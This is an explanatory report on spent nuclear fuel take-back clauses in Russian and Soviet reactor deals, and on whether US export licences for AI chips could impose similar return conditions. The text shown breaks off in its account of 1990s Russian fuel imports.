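# Spent Fuel Take-Back Clauses in Nuclear Supply Contracts, and Whether AI Chip Export Licences Should Copy Them

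## Spent fuel, AI chips and the question of getting them back

A take-back clause, agreed as part of a sale, requires the buyer to return the item after use and the supplier to accept it. The main examples come from nuclear power, where some suppliers sell reactor fuel on this condition. The Soviet Union did so with its allies, and Russia has agreed such terms with Iran for the Bushehr reactor and with Bangladesh for the Rooppur plant. Used fuel, or spent fuel, contains plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, and it stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

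AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, are a much newer strategic export. The United States decides which foreign buyers may have the most capable ones, but the buyer owns the chips after the sale. A government that wanted them back could make their return a condition of the sale, as nuclear suppliers do with spent fuel, or it could offer to buy them later. How well the nuclear practice suits chips depends first on what spent fuel is and how suppliers sell reactors.

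### The life of a fuel assembly

Most power reactors run on uranium oxide, a ceramic. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For the most common reactor types, an enrichment plant raises that share to as much as 5 per cent, producing low-enriched uranium. A factory forms this into pellets about a centimetre across, stacks the pellets in zirconium alloy tubes to make fuel rods, and fixes the rods together in a bundle called a fuel assembly. A typical assembly for a pressurised water reactor is about four metres long and 20 centimetres across and holds some 460 kilograms of uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Managing Spent Fuel from Nuclear Power Reactors* (2011). Operators load, count, move and return fuel by the assembly.

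The core of a large, 1,000-megawatt reactor holds 120 to 200 fuel assemblies. Each stays in for three to seven years and yields about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to *Lifecycle of Nuclear Fuel* (2019), in the Bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear material. The fuel counts as spent when it can no longer sustain the reaction. Every year the operator replaces about 40 spent assemblies, weighing roughly 20 tonnes, with fresh ones.

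A spent fuel assembly looks much like a new one, but its contents have changed. About 93 per cent of the heavy material is still uranium. About 5 per cent is fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which give off most of the radiation and heat in the early decades. The remaining 1.2 per cent is plutonium, which was not in the fresh fuel and forms in the reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons.

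The operator lowers the spent assembly straight into a pool beside the reactor, where the water cools it and blocks the radiation. Its heat output falls about tenfold between the fourth day and the end of the first year, about tenfold again by the tenth year, and by a further factor of five by the hundredth. If a pool lost its water in the early years, the fuel could become hot enough to set its zirconium tubes alight and release radioactive material, so operators don't rush this stage. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an operator could easily move the fuel five years after discharge into dry casks, which are steel canisters inside a thick, air-cooled concrete shell. Many operators leave it in the pool much longer, sometimes for decades. Under any take-back promise, the supplier therefore collects the fuel years after it leaves the reactor, in shielded containers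 that can weigh 150 tonnes or more when loaded for rail.

After storage, spent fuel can be disposed of directly or reprocessed. In direct disposal, the owner seals the fuel in containers and buries it hundreds of metres down in a geological repository. In reprocessing, a plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates it into uranium, plutonium and high-level waste, a residue that holds much of the original radioactivity. The plant's customers can make the uranium and plutonium into new fuel. A country whose fuel is reprocessed must still bury the high-level waste in a repository.

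Few countries reprocess their spent fuel, and only France does so systematically. In *Time for Nuclear Recycling*, Pochon (2026) estimates that reactors worldwide discharge about 10,500 tonnes of spent fuel a year and that only about 15 per cent of it is reprocessed. The rest sits in storage, in many cases while governments decide what to do with it. Pochon, who spent a long career in the French nuclear programme and is sympathetic to recycling, says the main reason is that uranium is too cheap to justify the plants.

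French and British plants have also reprocessed fuel for foreign customers, but their terms were the opposite of a take-back clause. The customer eventually had to take everything back, including the high-level waste, so sending spent fuel abroad does not by itself get rid of it. Germany and Japan both received their waste.

### Why a supplier may want it back and a buyer may want it gone

The security case for returning spent fuel rests on the plutonium in it. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it must assume someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. At 1.2 per cent plutonium, a single spent assembly contains about 5.5 kilograms, so two assemblies exceed a significant quantity. A large reactor discharges about thirty significant quantities every year.

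Extracting the plutonium from spent fuel requires a reprocessing plant. The IAEA estimates that a state that already had one, with tested methods and the other parts of a weapon ready, would need one to three months to turn the plutonium into weapon components. The corresponding estimate for fresh low-enriched uranium is three to twelve months. Spent fuel is therefore closer to a weapon than fresh fuel is, so a supplier willing to ship fresh fuel may still have good reason to worry about the spent fuel.

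This worry has limits. Pochon notes that states that made plutonium for weapons mostly took it from lightly irradiated fuel in purpose-built reactors, not from power stations. Spent fuel is also very hard to steal, because for about a hundred years anyone who stood a metre from an assembly for three or four hours would receive a dose that kills half of adults. But the radiation does little to stop a government with shielded equipment, and it fades while nearly all the plutonium remains.

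The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes safeguards as technical measures for verifying that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use. Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, take measurements and compare the results with the declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. They do not take the material away, so a spent assembly that passes every inspection stays where its owner keeps it.

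Suppliers also have commercial motives. Before Russia legalised the import of foreign spent fuel for storage and reprocessing in 2001, its nuclear ministry, Minatom, told parliament that the business could earn up to $1 billion a year and that reprocessed fuel would be valuable once natural uranium ran short. Chuen's *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel* reports these arguments and one from the head of a leading Russian nuclear institute, who said that customers wanted to send their fuel back and that Russia would win reactor orders if it agreed. Opponents answered that Minatom had inflated the earnings and that the fuel might stay in Russia for good. Minatom was promoting the plan, so its revenue figures deserve little weight. The claim about reactor orders is easier to believe because it depends only on buyers wanting to get rid of their spent fuel.

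Someone must guard spent fuel and account for it for as long as it exists, and must keep it away from people and groundwater for hundreds of thousands of years. Dry stores were meant to be temporary, with first licences of 20 to 40 years, but the IAEA now thinks some may have to last 120 years or more, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Home and dry*. No country has yet begun permanent disposal, though Finland is the closest. In October 2026 its government granted the waste company Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, after more than forty years of work, as World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports. Posiva must still pass a final inspection and has given no starting date. It expects to bury fuel until the 2120s.

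The Finnish licence covers 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel. A country with one large reactor would discharge perhaps 1,200 tonnes in sixty years, less than a fifth as much, but would still need a site, decades of research and a regulator able to judge the result. A supplier's offer to take the fuel away is therefore valuable to a newcomer to nuclear power. The US National Academies also saw a security benefit, because fuel supplied with a promise of removal gives states a strong incentive to rely on foreign suppliers when they might otherwise invest in their own fuel plants.

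A supplier can also keep some control over spent fuel without taking it back. Chuen explains that countries using fuel of American origin need the United States' consent to send it to a third country for storage or reprocessing. This requirement does not oblige anyone to return the fuel.

### The layers of a reactor sale

Reactor fuel, unlike coal, is usually sold as part of a much larger transaction, and a promise about its return can be made at more than one level of that transaction.

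In the Russian sales that matter most here, the top document is an intergovernmental agreement, a treaty-level text between the two states. It establishes that the project will go ahead and on what principles, and it often includes the loan that pays for most of it. A buyer can also choose its supplier by competitive tender, which *Nuclear project development* (Frank and Fork, 2022) treats as the usual route, with direct negotiation through intergovernmental agreements as an alternative. Rosatom, the state corporation that took over Minatom's work, is well placed for direct negotiation because it can offer design, construction, training and fuel together, often with Russian finance. OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026) calls it a one-stop shop.

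The main contract sits below the agreement and is between the company that will own the plant and the company that will build it. It is very long (Frank and Fork, both practising lawyers, imagine a draft of 3,000 pages) and covers engineering, procurement and construction. It may also cover fuel, but more often fuel has its own contract, which follows the main one and sets out deliveries.

At Egypt's El Dabaa plant, an agreement between governments came before the contracts. Russia and Egypt signed it in November 2015, with a Russian loan of $25 billion towards the $30 billion project. The agreement already covered spent fuel management, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia formalises deal to build Egypt's first reactors* (2015). The contracts took effect two years later. World Nuclear News' *'Notice to proceed' contracts signed for El Dabaa* reports that under them Rosatom will build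 four reactors, supply fuel for the life of the plant, help run it for the first ten years, build a store for the spent fuel and provide the containers. Kazakhstan also signed an intergovernmental agreement, on principles and loan finance, before the construction contract for its first nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom signs EPC contract for Kazakhstan nuclear plant*.

A promise to take back spent fuel can be made in a commercial contract or in a treaty between states, and the choice matters because the two last for different lengths of time. Frank and Fork estimate that the main contract between a plant's owner and its builder lasts about ten years. A country's first nuclear programme can last a century, from early planning to dismantling the plant. The first spent fuel may not be cool enough to transport until the main contract has ended, and the last will leave the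 reactor decades later. Over such a period a company's promise is a weak guarantee, and a treaty is a stronger one if both states still exist and remain on good terms.

El Dabaa also shows that managing spent fuel and taking it back are separate services. A supplier can build a storage facility for the buyer without having to take back the fuel.

### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which developed from graphics processors for video games. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and customers in other countries can use them over a network.

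Washington restricts exports of AI chips because the same computing power serves civilian and military ends. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), attributes the policy partly to concern that chips with AI applications could help malicious actors and strengthen the military and computing capabilities of American adversaries. China is the main concern, and US governments have been tightening its access to advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to the CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. But the United States also wants the rest of the world to build on American technology. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences for AI chips, said it aimed both to promote the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commerce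 and to prevent uses of it that threaten national security. BIS (2026) now calls these chips "super intelligence" chips, though most people still say AI chips.

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. Officials consider who will receive the item and what for, then refuse or approve the application. They may attach licence conditions, and an exporter who breaches one violates export law. The rules on which chips need a licence for which country change often. In January 2026 BIS moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Pillsbury explains. In November it extended the licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, with an exception for some US-headquartered users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

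An export licence governs where a chip may go but does not ordinarily require its return. In an ordinary sale ownership passes to the buyer, and the seller cannot demand the chip back when a newer model appears or when relations between the two countries worsen. Export rules can still apply to some extent after the sale, because passing a controlled chip on to someone else may need another licence. The United States therefore has roughly the same power over an exported chip as over American-origin spent fuel in a foreign storage pool, with a say in where it goes next but no right to take it back. When BIS tightens an export rule, as it did for Malaysia, the chips already in that country's data centres stay there.

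A government that wanted to change this could act before the chip is exported or after. It could make a take-back clause a condition of the export licence, so that before the chip left the country, the buyer was bound to return it eventually and the supplier was bound to accept it. The licence would then have to define the chip's end of life, meaning the event or date that triggers the duty to return it. Alternatively, the government could let the sale go through as sales do now and offer to buy the chip later, at a price negotiated then, and the owner could refuse. Should the United States require return when the chip is sold, or should governments buy chips back later if they want them?

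## What a take-back clause obliges each side to do

A take-back clause obliges the buyer to return the item and the supplier to accept it, and the parties agree to both duties at the time of the sale. An agreement that lacks either duty, or that the parties make only after the buyer has the item, is not a take-back clause, even if the fuel is eventually returned. The 2005 protocol between Russia and Iran on Bushehr includes both duties in one sentence, under which Iranian organisations "shall transfer" the spent fuel and Russian organisations "shall accept" it, according to FAOLEX's *Protocol amending Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*, an entry in a United Nations database of laws and treaties.

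The two duties define a take-back clause, but whether it works depends on six further terms: who owns the item at each stage, what event makes its return due, how long the parties then have, who pays, who keeps what is left after treatment, and what happens if one side breaks its promise.

### The eight terms

The duty to return should cover every fuel assembly. Two assemblies hold more than a significant quantity of plutonium, so a buyer that sent back 98 out of 100 could still have enough for a weapon. If the buyer has no duty to return the fuel, the supplier is only offering a disposal service, which the buyer can decline. The buyer the supplier worries about, one that wants the plutonium, has the most reason to decline.

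The supplier's duty to accept spent fuel protects the buyer. A country that expects its fuel to leave may not build a long-term store or look for a repository site, and if the supplier then declines the fuel, that work starts decades late. A supplier might decline because of a new government, opposition near the storage site or a change in the law. Even "shall accept" may not be absolute. Under the Russia–Iran protocol, each side acts according to its own country's laws, which a parliament can amend.

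Legal ownership often passes to the buyer on delivery, so a take-back clause has to return it to the supplier at a definite point, such as the plant gate, the border or the supplier's store. If the contract names no such point, the parties may argue after an accident or a bankruptcy about who owned the fuel at the time. Each side may prefer the other to own spent fuel, but several parties may want a valuable item, such as a chip that still works. If the buyer goes bankrupt, its creditors may claim the item, and a supplier who holds only a promise of return may have no better claim than they do.

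A take-back clause has to define when the fuel must be returned. Fuel is too hot to transport when it first leaves the reactor, so the return should fall due after a later event, such as a measured fall in heat output or a fixed number of years in a cooling pool. The clause should also cover reactors that close early and fuel assemblies that leak. Without a defined event, a buyer can keep the fuel for decades without breaching the contract, because it can always say that the fuel is still cooling.

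The parties need a deadline for the return, and it helps if outsiders know what it is. When Russia and Iran signed their fuel documents in February 2005, an Iranian official said that one of them had "set a date for return of spent fuel", The Media Line reported, but the protocol's text contains no date. A deadline in a confidential contract may bind the two parties, but a third government cannot use it to tell whether the fuel is late.

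Transport and treatment cost a lot, and a contract that leaves the price for later gives the supplier a strong bargaining position, because by then the buyer's storage pool is filling up and few others, if any, will take the fuel. A buyer who dislikes the price may delay sending the fuel back, which defeats the clause's security purpose. One precaution is to collect the money while the reactor is earning revenue. Rosatom is building four VVER-1200 reactors at Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. The project company must pay 0.15 US cents per kilowatt-hour into a fund for managing spent fuel and waste, and the same amount into a fund for dismantling the plant (Bilezikçi Pekar, 2014, *Turkey's Nuclear Power Plans and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Options*). If the reactors ran 90% of the time, the waste fund would receive about $57 million a year. The plant is expected to produce about 90 tonnes of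 spent fuel a year, according to its environmental assessment, so the fund would receive about $630 per kilogram, which must also cover other waste.

A contract can set up a fund, and so establish where the money comes from, without making clear who owes what. Two opposition members of the Turkish parliament's foreign affairs committee raised this problem in their dissent to the parliament's (TBMM) 2010 report on the Akkuyu agreement. They argued that the agreement listed the transport, storage and disposal of spent fuel among the costs but did not make clear who would pay them.

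If the supplier reprocesses the fuel, the clause should say who keeps the uranium, the plutonium and the high-level waste. Buyers care a great deal about this term because nobody wants the waste. Russia used to insist on sending reprocessing waste back to the fuel's owner, and Bilezikçi Pekar notes that the International Panel on Fissile Materials thought this was the most likely reason for the lack of foreign customers. If the clause doesn't settle this, a buyer may discover long after the fuel has gone that it needs a repository.

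The last term is the remedy for breach. In February 2005 President Putin promised President Bush that Russia would stop assisting Iran if it failed to return its spent fuel, according to RIA Novosti (2005). Cutting off help is a natural remedy because a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two. But the supplier loses a customer, and the threat weakens as the plant ages. After the last refuelling the buyer needs no more fuel, while the final core and the spent fuel in the pool are still on the site. A deposit, which the buyer pays at the sale and recovers when the item goes back, still gives the buyer some incentive at that stage, provided that inflation hasn't wiped out its value.

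The buyer also needs a remedy if the supplier refuses to take back the fuel. Compensation might pay for a storage facility, but the buyer would still have to find a town willing to host it.

### Five arrangements that resemble a take-back clause

Several other arrangements also give a supplier some hold over spent fuel, or lead to its removal, and people often confuse them with take-back.

| Arrangement | Must the buyer return the item? | Must the supplier accept it? | When do the parties agree this? |
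|---|---|---|---|
| Take-back clause | Yes, after use | Yes | With the sale |
| Lease | Yes, when the lease ends | Normally, as its owner | At the start; no sale takes place |
| Reprocessing service | No, unless the owner buys the service | Only under a service contract, often with the waste going back | Usually after the sale |
| Consent right | No | No | With the sale |
| Conditional right of return | Only if the supplier demands it after a specified breach | No | With the sale |
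| Later buyback | No, the owner can refuse | No, the supplier need not offer | After the sale |

Leasing causes the most confusion, because officials use the word for almost any deal in which the fuel goes back. When Sergei Kiriyenko ran Rosatom, he offered "leasing solutions" for Russian-origin fuel over the whole life of a plant, and Bilezikçi Pekar also describes the Bushehr arrangement as leasing. In a true lease, the supplier keeps title to the fuel. The US government owned the enriched uranium that American reactor operators used, and charged them for using it, until 1964, when Congress first allowed private ownership. Because a lessor still owns the fuel, it has a stronger legal claim to its return than a seller has, and will find it harder to disown the fuel later, but ownership does not ensure that the fuel is shipped back.

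A company can reprocess spent fuel that it did not supply. In January 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up, the British MP Paul Flynn asked whether British reprocessors might take spent fuel from eastern Europe for safe management. The minister replied that the industry was offering services there on commercial terms, and that any reprocessing contract "would need to include options for the return of wastes" (Hansard, 1992). Britain had not supplied the fuel and had no duty to take it, and no east European country had a duty to send it.

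A consent right, like the American one over fuel of US origin, lets the supplier veto what the buyer later does with the fuel. Japan's nuclear cooperation agreement with Turkey, in force since 2014, requires the supplier government's written consent before any enrichment or reprocessing, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). Japan could use that right to stop Turkey from extracting plutonium from the material it covers, but the right gives Japan no say if Turkey does nothing with its spent fuel.

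Under section 123 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, as amended to 2024, a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with a country that isn't a recognised nuclear-weapon state must give the United States the right to require the return of the material and equipment it supplied, and of any plutonium the partner produced with them. The right applies only if the partner explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A partner that does neither can keep its spent fuel indefinitely, and the United States never has to accept it. The right is weak because it takes effect when the other government has already decided to defy the United States, and a country that has tested a bomb is unlikely to return its plutonium.

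A later buyback requires no preparation, and it can cover items that the supplier sold years earlier without conditions. "Buyback" is hardly the right word for spent fuel, since the owner would normally expect to pay someone to take it away. For a chip with years of use left, the government would pay the owner.

### Akkuyu, where the fuel "may" go to Russia

Article 12.2 of the Russian–Turkish agreement of May 2010 does not meet the definition of a take-back clause, because it obliges neither Turkey to return spent fuel nor Russia to accept it. Under the article, which Bilezikçi Pekar quotes, spent fuel of Russian origin "may be reprocessed in the Russian Federation", subject to a separate agreement that the two governments "may" reach. The agreement does make the project company responsible, under Article 12.4, for managing the waste and dismantling the plant.

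Statements about Akkuyu have often described a firmer commitment than the agreement contains. While Russia was pursuing the contract, Putin, then prime minister, said it was "ready to take back spent nuclear fuel for reprocessing", as Industrial Info Resources reported. Climate Scorecard's *Turkey* goes further and says the fuel will return to Russia under the agreement. An expert interviewed by Daily Sabah said only that the agreement leaves open the possibility of reprocessing in Russia. When the two countries signed, World Nuclear News correctly reported that any cooperation on used fuel would come under separate terms.

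The environmental assessment estimates that the plant will produce 5,382 tonnes of spent fuel over sixty years, four-fifths of what the Finnish repository is licensed to hold. Andrei Ozharovsky, a Russian nuclear expert working with the environmental group Bellona (2017), warned that failing to settle where the fuel will go could lead to a crisis later. The spent fuel will remain even if the project company is wound up, and the dissenters in the TBMM report found that the agreement assigned responsibility for the waste during the project but left its fate after dismantling unclear.

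Akkuyu also shows that holding title to spent fuel doesn't by itself create a duty to remove it. According to OSW, Rosatom is to keep ownership of the plant throughout its working life, so a Russian-controlled company will be in charge of the spent fuel from the day it leaves the reactor. Yet the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to move the fuel out of Turkey.

Such wording gives Russia very little towards the security aim. Russian control of the plant gives Moscow some hold over the plutonium while the reactors run, but that comes from owning the plant and would exist without Article 12.2. Commercially, the wording is rather convenient, because Rosatom can mention return when it is selling, keep the chance of reprocessing work later, and decline if the price or the politics turn out badly. Turkey can also decline, but the fuel will stay in Turkey if the two sides never agree.

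### Belarus, where the waste comes back

Russia's agreement with Belarus on spent fuel provides for the fuel to go to Russia for temporary storage and then processing, and for the radioactive waste to return to Belarus, according to FAOLEX's summary of the agreement. Terms like these amount to a take-back clause if the parties agree them with the sale and make them binding on both sides, because the fuel assemblies go back to the supplier. The buyer still has to keep the waste, which is a poor outcome for it.

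A take-back clause can still serve its security aim if the supplier keeps the plutonium and returns only the waste, which is dangerous to stand next to but useless for a bomb. A carelessly written clause that returned the separated plutonium would leave the buyer closer to a bomb than if the fuel had never moved.

The supplier earns money from storage and processing and doesn't have to bury another country's waste, which makes the arrangement easier to defend at home. But it has less to offer the buyer, because the main attraction of take-back was not needing a repository, and the buyer still needs one, even if a smaller one would do.

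### Why few other suppliers make the offer

Russia is nearly alone in offering take-back for power-reactor fuel. Turkey's last tender before the 2010 agreement is weak evidence of this. World Nuclear News reported that the state electricity trader required take-back and that the only bid came from a Russian-led consortium, but the other companies could just as well have stayed away over price or financing.

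Rosatom can offer take-back partly because it belongs to the Russian state. A private reactor builder cannot promise that its country will admit foreign spent fuel, store it for decades and bury what remains, because only a state can make that commitment. Russian rules generally allow the waste from Russian-origin fuel to stay in Russia. OSW's 2026 study of Rosatom finds that potential competitors, mainly Western ones, cannot offer a similarly comprehensive package within one organisation and have to assemble large consortia. The study is about construction, services and finance, but its argument probably applies more strongly to spent fuel.

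Most other supplier governments would find the promise very hard to make. None of them has a working repository for its own spent fuel, and voters who object to burying domestic waste are unlikely to welcome imports. France has reprocessing plants, but French law forbids the disposal of foreign radioactive waste on its territory. The United States has taken back fuel from foreign research reactors, where the quantities are small and the uranium was often highly enriched, but it has no permanent disposal site for the tens of thousands of tonnes from its own power stations. In the agreement for a second Turkish plant, at Sinop, Japan offered Turkey "best endeavours" to cooperate on matters including technology for managing spent fuel, according to the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That offer does not commit anyone to removing the fuel.

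In July 2006, after disappointing earnings and strong public pressure, Kiriyenko announced that Russia would not import foreign spent fuel, but confirmed that Rosatom would continue to take back some fuel of Russian origin. According to Bilezikçi Pekar, Russia had no plant in 2014 that could reprocess fuel from the VVER-1200, the reactor model it was selling to Turkey. Russia's offer therefore depends as much on its willingness to store the fuel for a long time as on its ability to reprocess it. A government that took back AI chips would avoid most of this difficulty because retired chips don't need a repository.

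## Soviet take-back from Eastern Europe and Finland

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union took back spent fuel from power reactors it had sold to its allies and Finland. The reactors kept discharging fuel after the supplier's prices, laws and borders had changed, so their history is a good test of the duty to accept spent fuel.

The exported reactors were all VVERs, the Soviet type of pressurised water reactor. The number in a model's name is its approximate electrical output in megawatts. When the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, 21 VVERs were running in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary, all but one of them VVER-440s. Finland had two more VVER-440s at Loviisa. Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia also had Soviet reactors, but these republics were part of the Soviet Union until 1991, so their fuel could go to Russia without leaving the country.

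### How the fuel went back

Soviet reactor sales included fuel. Kaijser and Högselius describe the routine in *Resurs eller avfall?* ("Resource or waste?", 2007), a study for Sweden's nuclear waste company. The Soviet Union enriched the uranium, made the fuel assemblies and delivered them. The used assemblies cooled for a couple of years in a pool beside the reactor, then went back to the Soviet Union by rail.

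VVER-440 fuel went to Mayak, the complex in the southern Urals that had produced plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Its reprocessing plant, RT-1, began treating civilian fuel in earnest in 1977. VVER-1000 fuel went to Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, also known as Krasnoyarsk-26, where the Soviet atomic ministry was building a much larger plant, RT-2. The fuel was stored in a pool that opened at the site in 1985, but RT-2 was never finished.

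*Difficult Legacy* (Cochran, Bowling and Powers, 1996), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates that a VVER-440 discharges about 12 tonnes of spent fuel a year and a VVER-1000 about 20. Bulgaria sent 21 shipments to Mayak between 1979 and 1988. Finland sent 13 between 1981 and the end of 1994, totalling 280 tonnes of fuel. The study puts the plutonium content of VVER fuel at about 9 kilograms a tonne, so the Finnish shipments contained about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium, more than 300 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Finland did not have to take back the plutonium or the high-level waste.

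The system worked for years by the measure that matters most for security. It moved large amounts of plutonium from countries without nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of them.

### Free return, and who paid for it

Bulgaria paid nothing for this service until 1988. Kudrik (1998), writing for Bellona, calls the arrangement the "zero-value" principle. Mayak kept the uranium and plutonium it recovered, on the assumption that their value equalled the cost of reprocessing.

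The uranium recovered at RT-1 contained about 2.4 per cent uranium-235, so it could be used without further enrichment in the RBMK, the graphite-moderated type of reactor at Chernobyl. Soviet planners expected uranium to run short, as Bellona (2003) explains, and they meant to use the plutonium in breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume but need a large stock of it to start. The breeders fell years behind schedule, and Högselius (2010), in *The Decay of Communism*, finds that the plutonium from reprocessing was never put to use. Mayak could keep producing plutonium that it couldn't sell or burn only while the state covered the high cost of reprocessing.

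Finland paid a fee for the return of the Loviisa fuel, which the ministry had offered to take back in 1970. Kaijser and Högselius report that Moscow welcomed the income, which it could spend on its own nuclear plants. Because the two sides renegotiated the contract every five years, the price could change in small steps. Bulgaria paid nothing, so any charge was bound to come as a shock.

### Why Moscow wanted the fuel

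Kaijser and Högselius attribute the eastern European allies' return of spent fuel mainly to political compulsion. Moscow did not let their communist governments develop their own ways of dealing with the fuel, so they had to send it back to the Soviet Union. Their duty to return it came more from the alliance than from the wording of any contract.

Finland was outside the Soviet bloc and had some choice. The two historians interviewed Finns who had taken part in the negotiations, and their memories conflict. Kalevi Numminen, who ran the nuclear committee at the power company IVO, recalled that the Soviets explicitly demanded the spent fuel, formally on non-proliferation grounds. Antti Vuorinen, who headed the radiation safety authority, recalled that Moscow let the Finns decide. If Vuorinen was right, the Soviet Union had to accept the fuel but Finland did not have to return it, so the arrangement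 was not strictly a take-back clause. Some influential Finns would have preferred to keep the fuel as a resource. IVO and the safety authority were glad to send it away, which also let Finland show that its reactors had no military purpose.

Moscow valued control over plutonium, and the return agreement ruled out the possibility that Finland would sell its spent fuel to a country that wanted a bomb. But two facts suggest that this was not the main motive. First, Finland's other nuclear company, TVO, which bought reactors from Sweden and had its uranium enriched in the Soviet Union, sent a delegation to Moscow to ask about reprocessing, and the talks produced no agreement. A supplier that mainly wanted to collect plutonium would probably have tried harder, since spent fuel from a Swedish reactor also contains it. Second, when Mayak fell behind in the 1980s, the ministry was willing to leave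 fuel in allied countries for up to ten years.

The expected value of the plutonium explains this better. Moscow was keen on the fuel while it believed in breeder reactors, and grew less keen as they were delayed. Högselius (2009), in *Spent nuclear fuel policies in historical perspective*, names five influences on what countries do with their spent fuel. Three of them plainly influenced the Soviet system: military ambitions and non-proliferation, political culture, and energy policy. This history matters for the duty to accept because one of the supplier's reasons for wanting the fuel had largely disappeared before the Soviet Union collapsed.

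### A queue forms in the 1980s

Soviet engineers told an IAEA conference in Vienna in 1982 that reprocessing at Mayak and construction of RT-2 had slowed because their breeder programme was in trouble. Kaijser and Högselius suspect that this was partly an excuse and that RT-1 had technical problems. The plant's designers had planned for 400 tonnes a year. Two decades later it was still treating no more than 150, according to *Current Status of Government Regulation* (Dmitriev 2005), a paper on spent fuel imports by an official of the Russian nuclear regulator.

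From about 1980 Mayak was reluctant to take large new quantities of spent fuel. The ministry told the operators of VVER-440 plants to build extra stores, big enough for up to ten years of discharges, and most did, in Finland and eastern Europe as well as in the Soviet Union. The operators were annoyed, with some reason, because they had bought reactors on the understanding that the fuel would leave after a few years, and now they had to pay for buildings to keep it in.

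This was a delay, not a refusal, and it would have breached a take-back clause only if the clause had a deadline. It may also explain an oddity in the Bulgarian record. Kudrik says Bulgaria suspended its shipments because Mayak began to demand money in 1991, but also says the last free shipment went in 1988. Bulgaria finished a new storage pool at its Kozloduy plant in 1989. The shipments had probably stopped before Mayak began to charge for them.

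Cochran and colleagues note that a take-back agreement covered Lithuania's two large RBMK reactors, but none of their fuel ever went to Russia because the ministry had decided that reprocessing it wasn't worth the cost. Lithuania was a Soviet republic at the time, so this arrangement within one state is weak evidence of how Moscow would have treated a foreign buyer. But it shows that a duty to accept spent fuel can lapse without a dispute, simply because the supplier has no use for the fuel.

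Work on RT-2 stopped in 1989, with the plant about 30 per cent complete. The official reason was a lack of money. There had also been large protests, which the authorities had begun to tolerate after Chernobyl.

### New prices and a new law

The old terms for taking back fuel were already ending before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, as its government ran short of money and lost control over its allies. Czechoslovakia decided in 1990 to stop sending fuel because of the cost, and Bulgaria's agreement on free reprocessing expired the same year. Kaijser and Högselius describe a sudden, steep rise in what Russia charged for taking fuel as part of the turmoil after the collapse, but the trade report they cite for it dates from July 1990.

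Article 50 of the Russian Law on Environmental Protection then banned the import of radioactive waste and materials for storage or burial. This report dates the law to 1991, because Cochran and colleagues say it was adopted that December and Chuen also calls it a law of 1991. Kaijser and Högselius give 1992, the year it first stopped shipments. Dmitriev dates a later law of the same name to 10 January 1992, but this must be a slip for 2002, because that law includes amendments from 2001.

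The trade continued after the ban, partly because the ban exempted older contracts for fuel from plants that the Soviet Union had helped build. Russian officials regarded this fuel as "leased" and therefore not as an import, which gave the loose use of that word some legal force. Minatom also argued that spent fuel was a raw material rather than waste, and that it was bringing the fuel in for reprocessing rather than storage. This argument was reasonable for Mayak, which had a working reprocessing plant, but much weaker for Zheleznogorsk, which had only a storage pool and the abandoned construction site of a reprocessing plant.

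Three decrees in 1995 were meant to give the trade a firmer legal basis. The first, in January, allowed Zheleznogorsk to accept foreign fuel for temporary storage before reprocessing. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, tried to challenge it in the Constitutional Court, which declined to hear the case. The second, in April, dropped the provision for temporary storage and called for the products of reprocessing to go back to the country that sent the fuel. The third, No. 773 of 29 July, set out the procedure in detail, and Cochran and colleagues print a full translation.

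Decree 773 changed the terms for existing customers with plants that dated from before 1991. Russia would accept their spent fuel only if they took back the solid radioactive waste. It could keep the waste for up to 20 years to let it cool. (Chuen gives the period for return as thirty days and Kudrik as thirty years, but neither figure is in the translated text.) A country that had expected to give up its fuel permanently would now need somewhere to put the waste. Any uranium and plutonium that Russia didn't want would also go back, though a buyer without nuclear weapons would receive them only if all its nuclear activity was under IAEA safeguards. Returning this material could have defeated the security purpose of take-back.

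The decree also made acceptance a yearly decision. Minatom was to set the tonnage based on the buyers' applications, the capacity of the reprocessing plants and the state of the environment around them, and to agree the figure with regional and local authorities. For new Russian-designed plants abroad, the obligation to accept spent fuel was to be part of the intergovernmental agreement. But even that obligation would be subject to the annual procedure, so a buyer whose storage pool was full had no guarantee that Russia would take its fuel that year.

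### Lebed's telegram

Three years later Alexander Lebed, the governor of Krasnoyarsk territory, which includes Zheleznogorsk, stopped a shipment of spent fuel due from the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. In October 1998 he telegraphed the prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, that he would let in no more spent fuel unless the price rose from $285 to $500 a kilogram, as Nilsen (1998) reported for Bellona.

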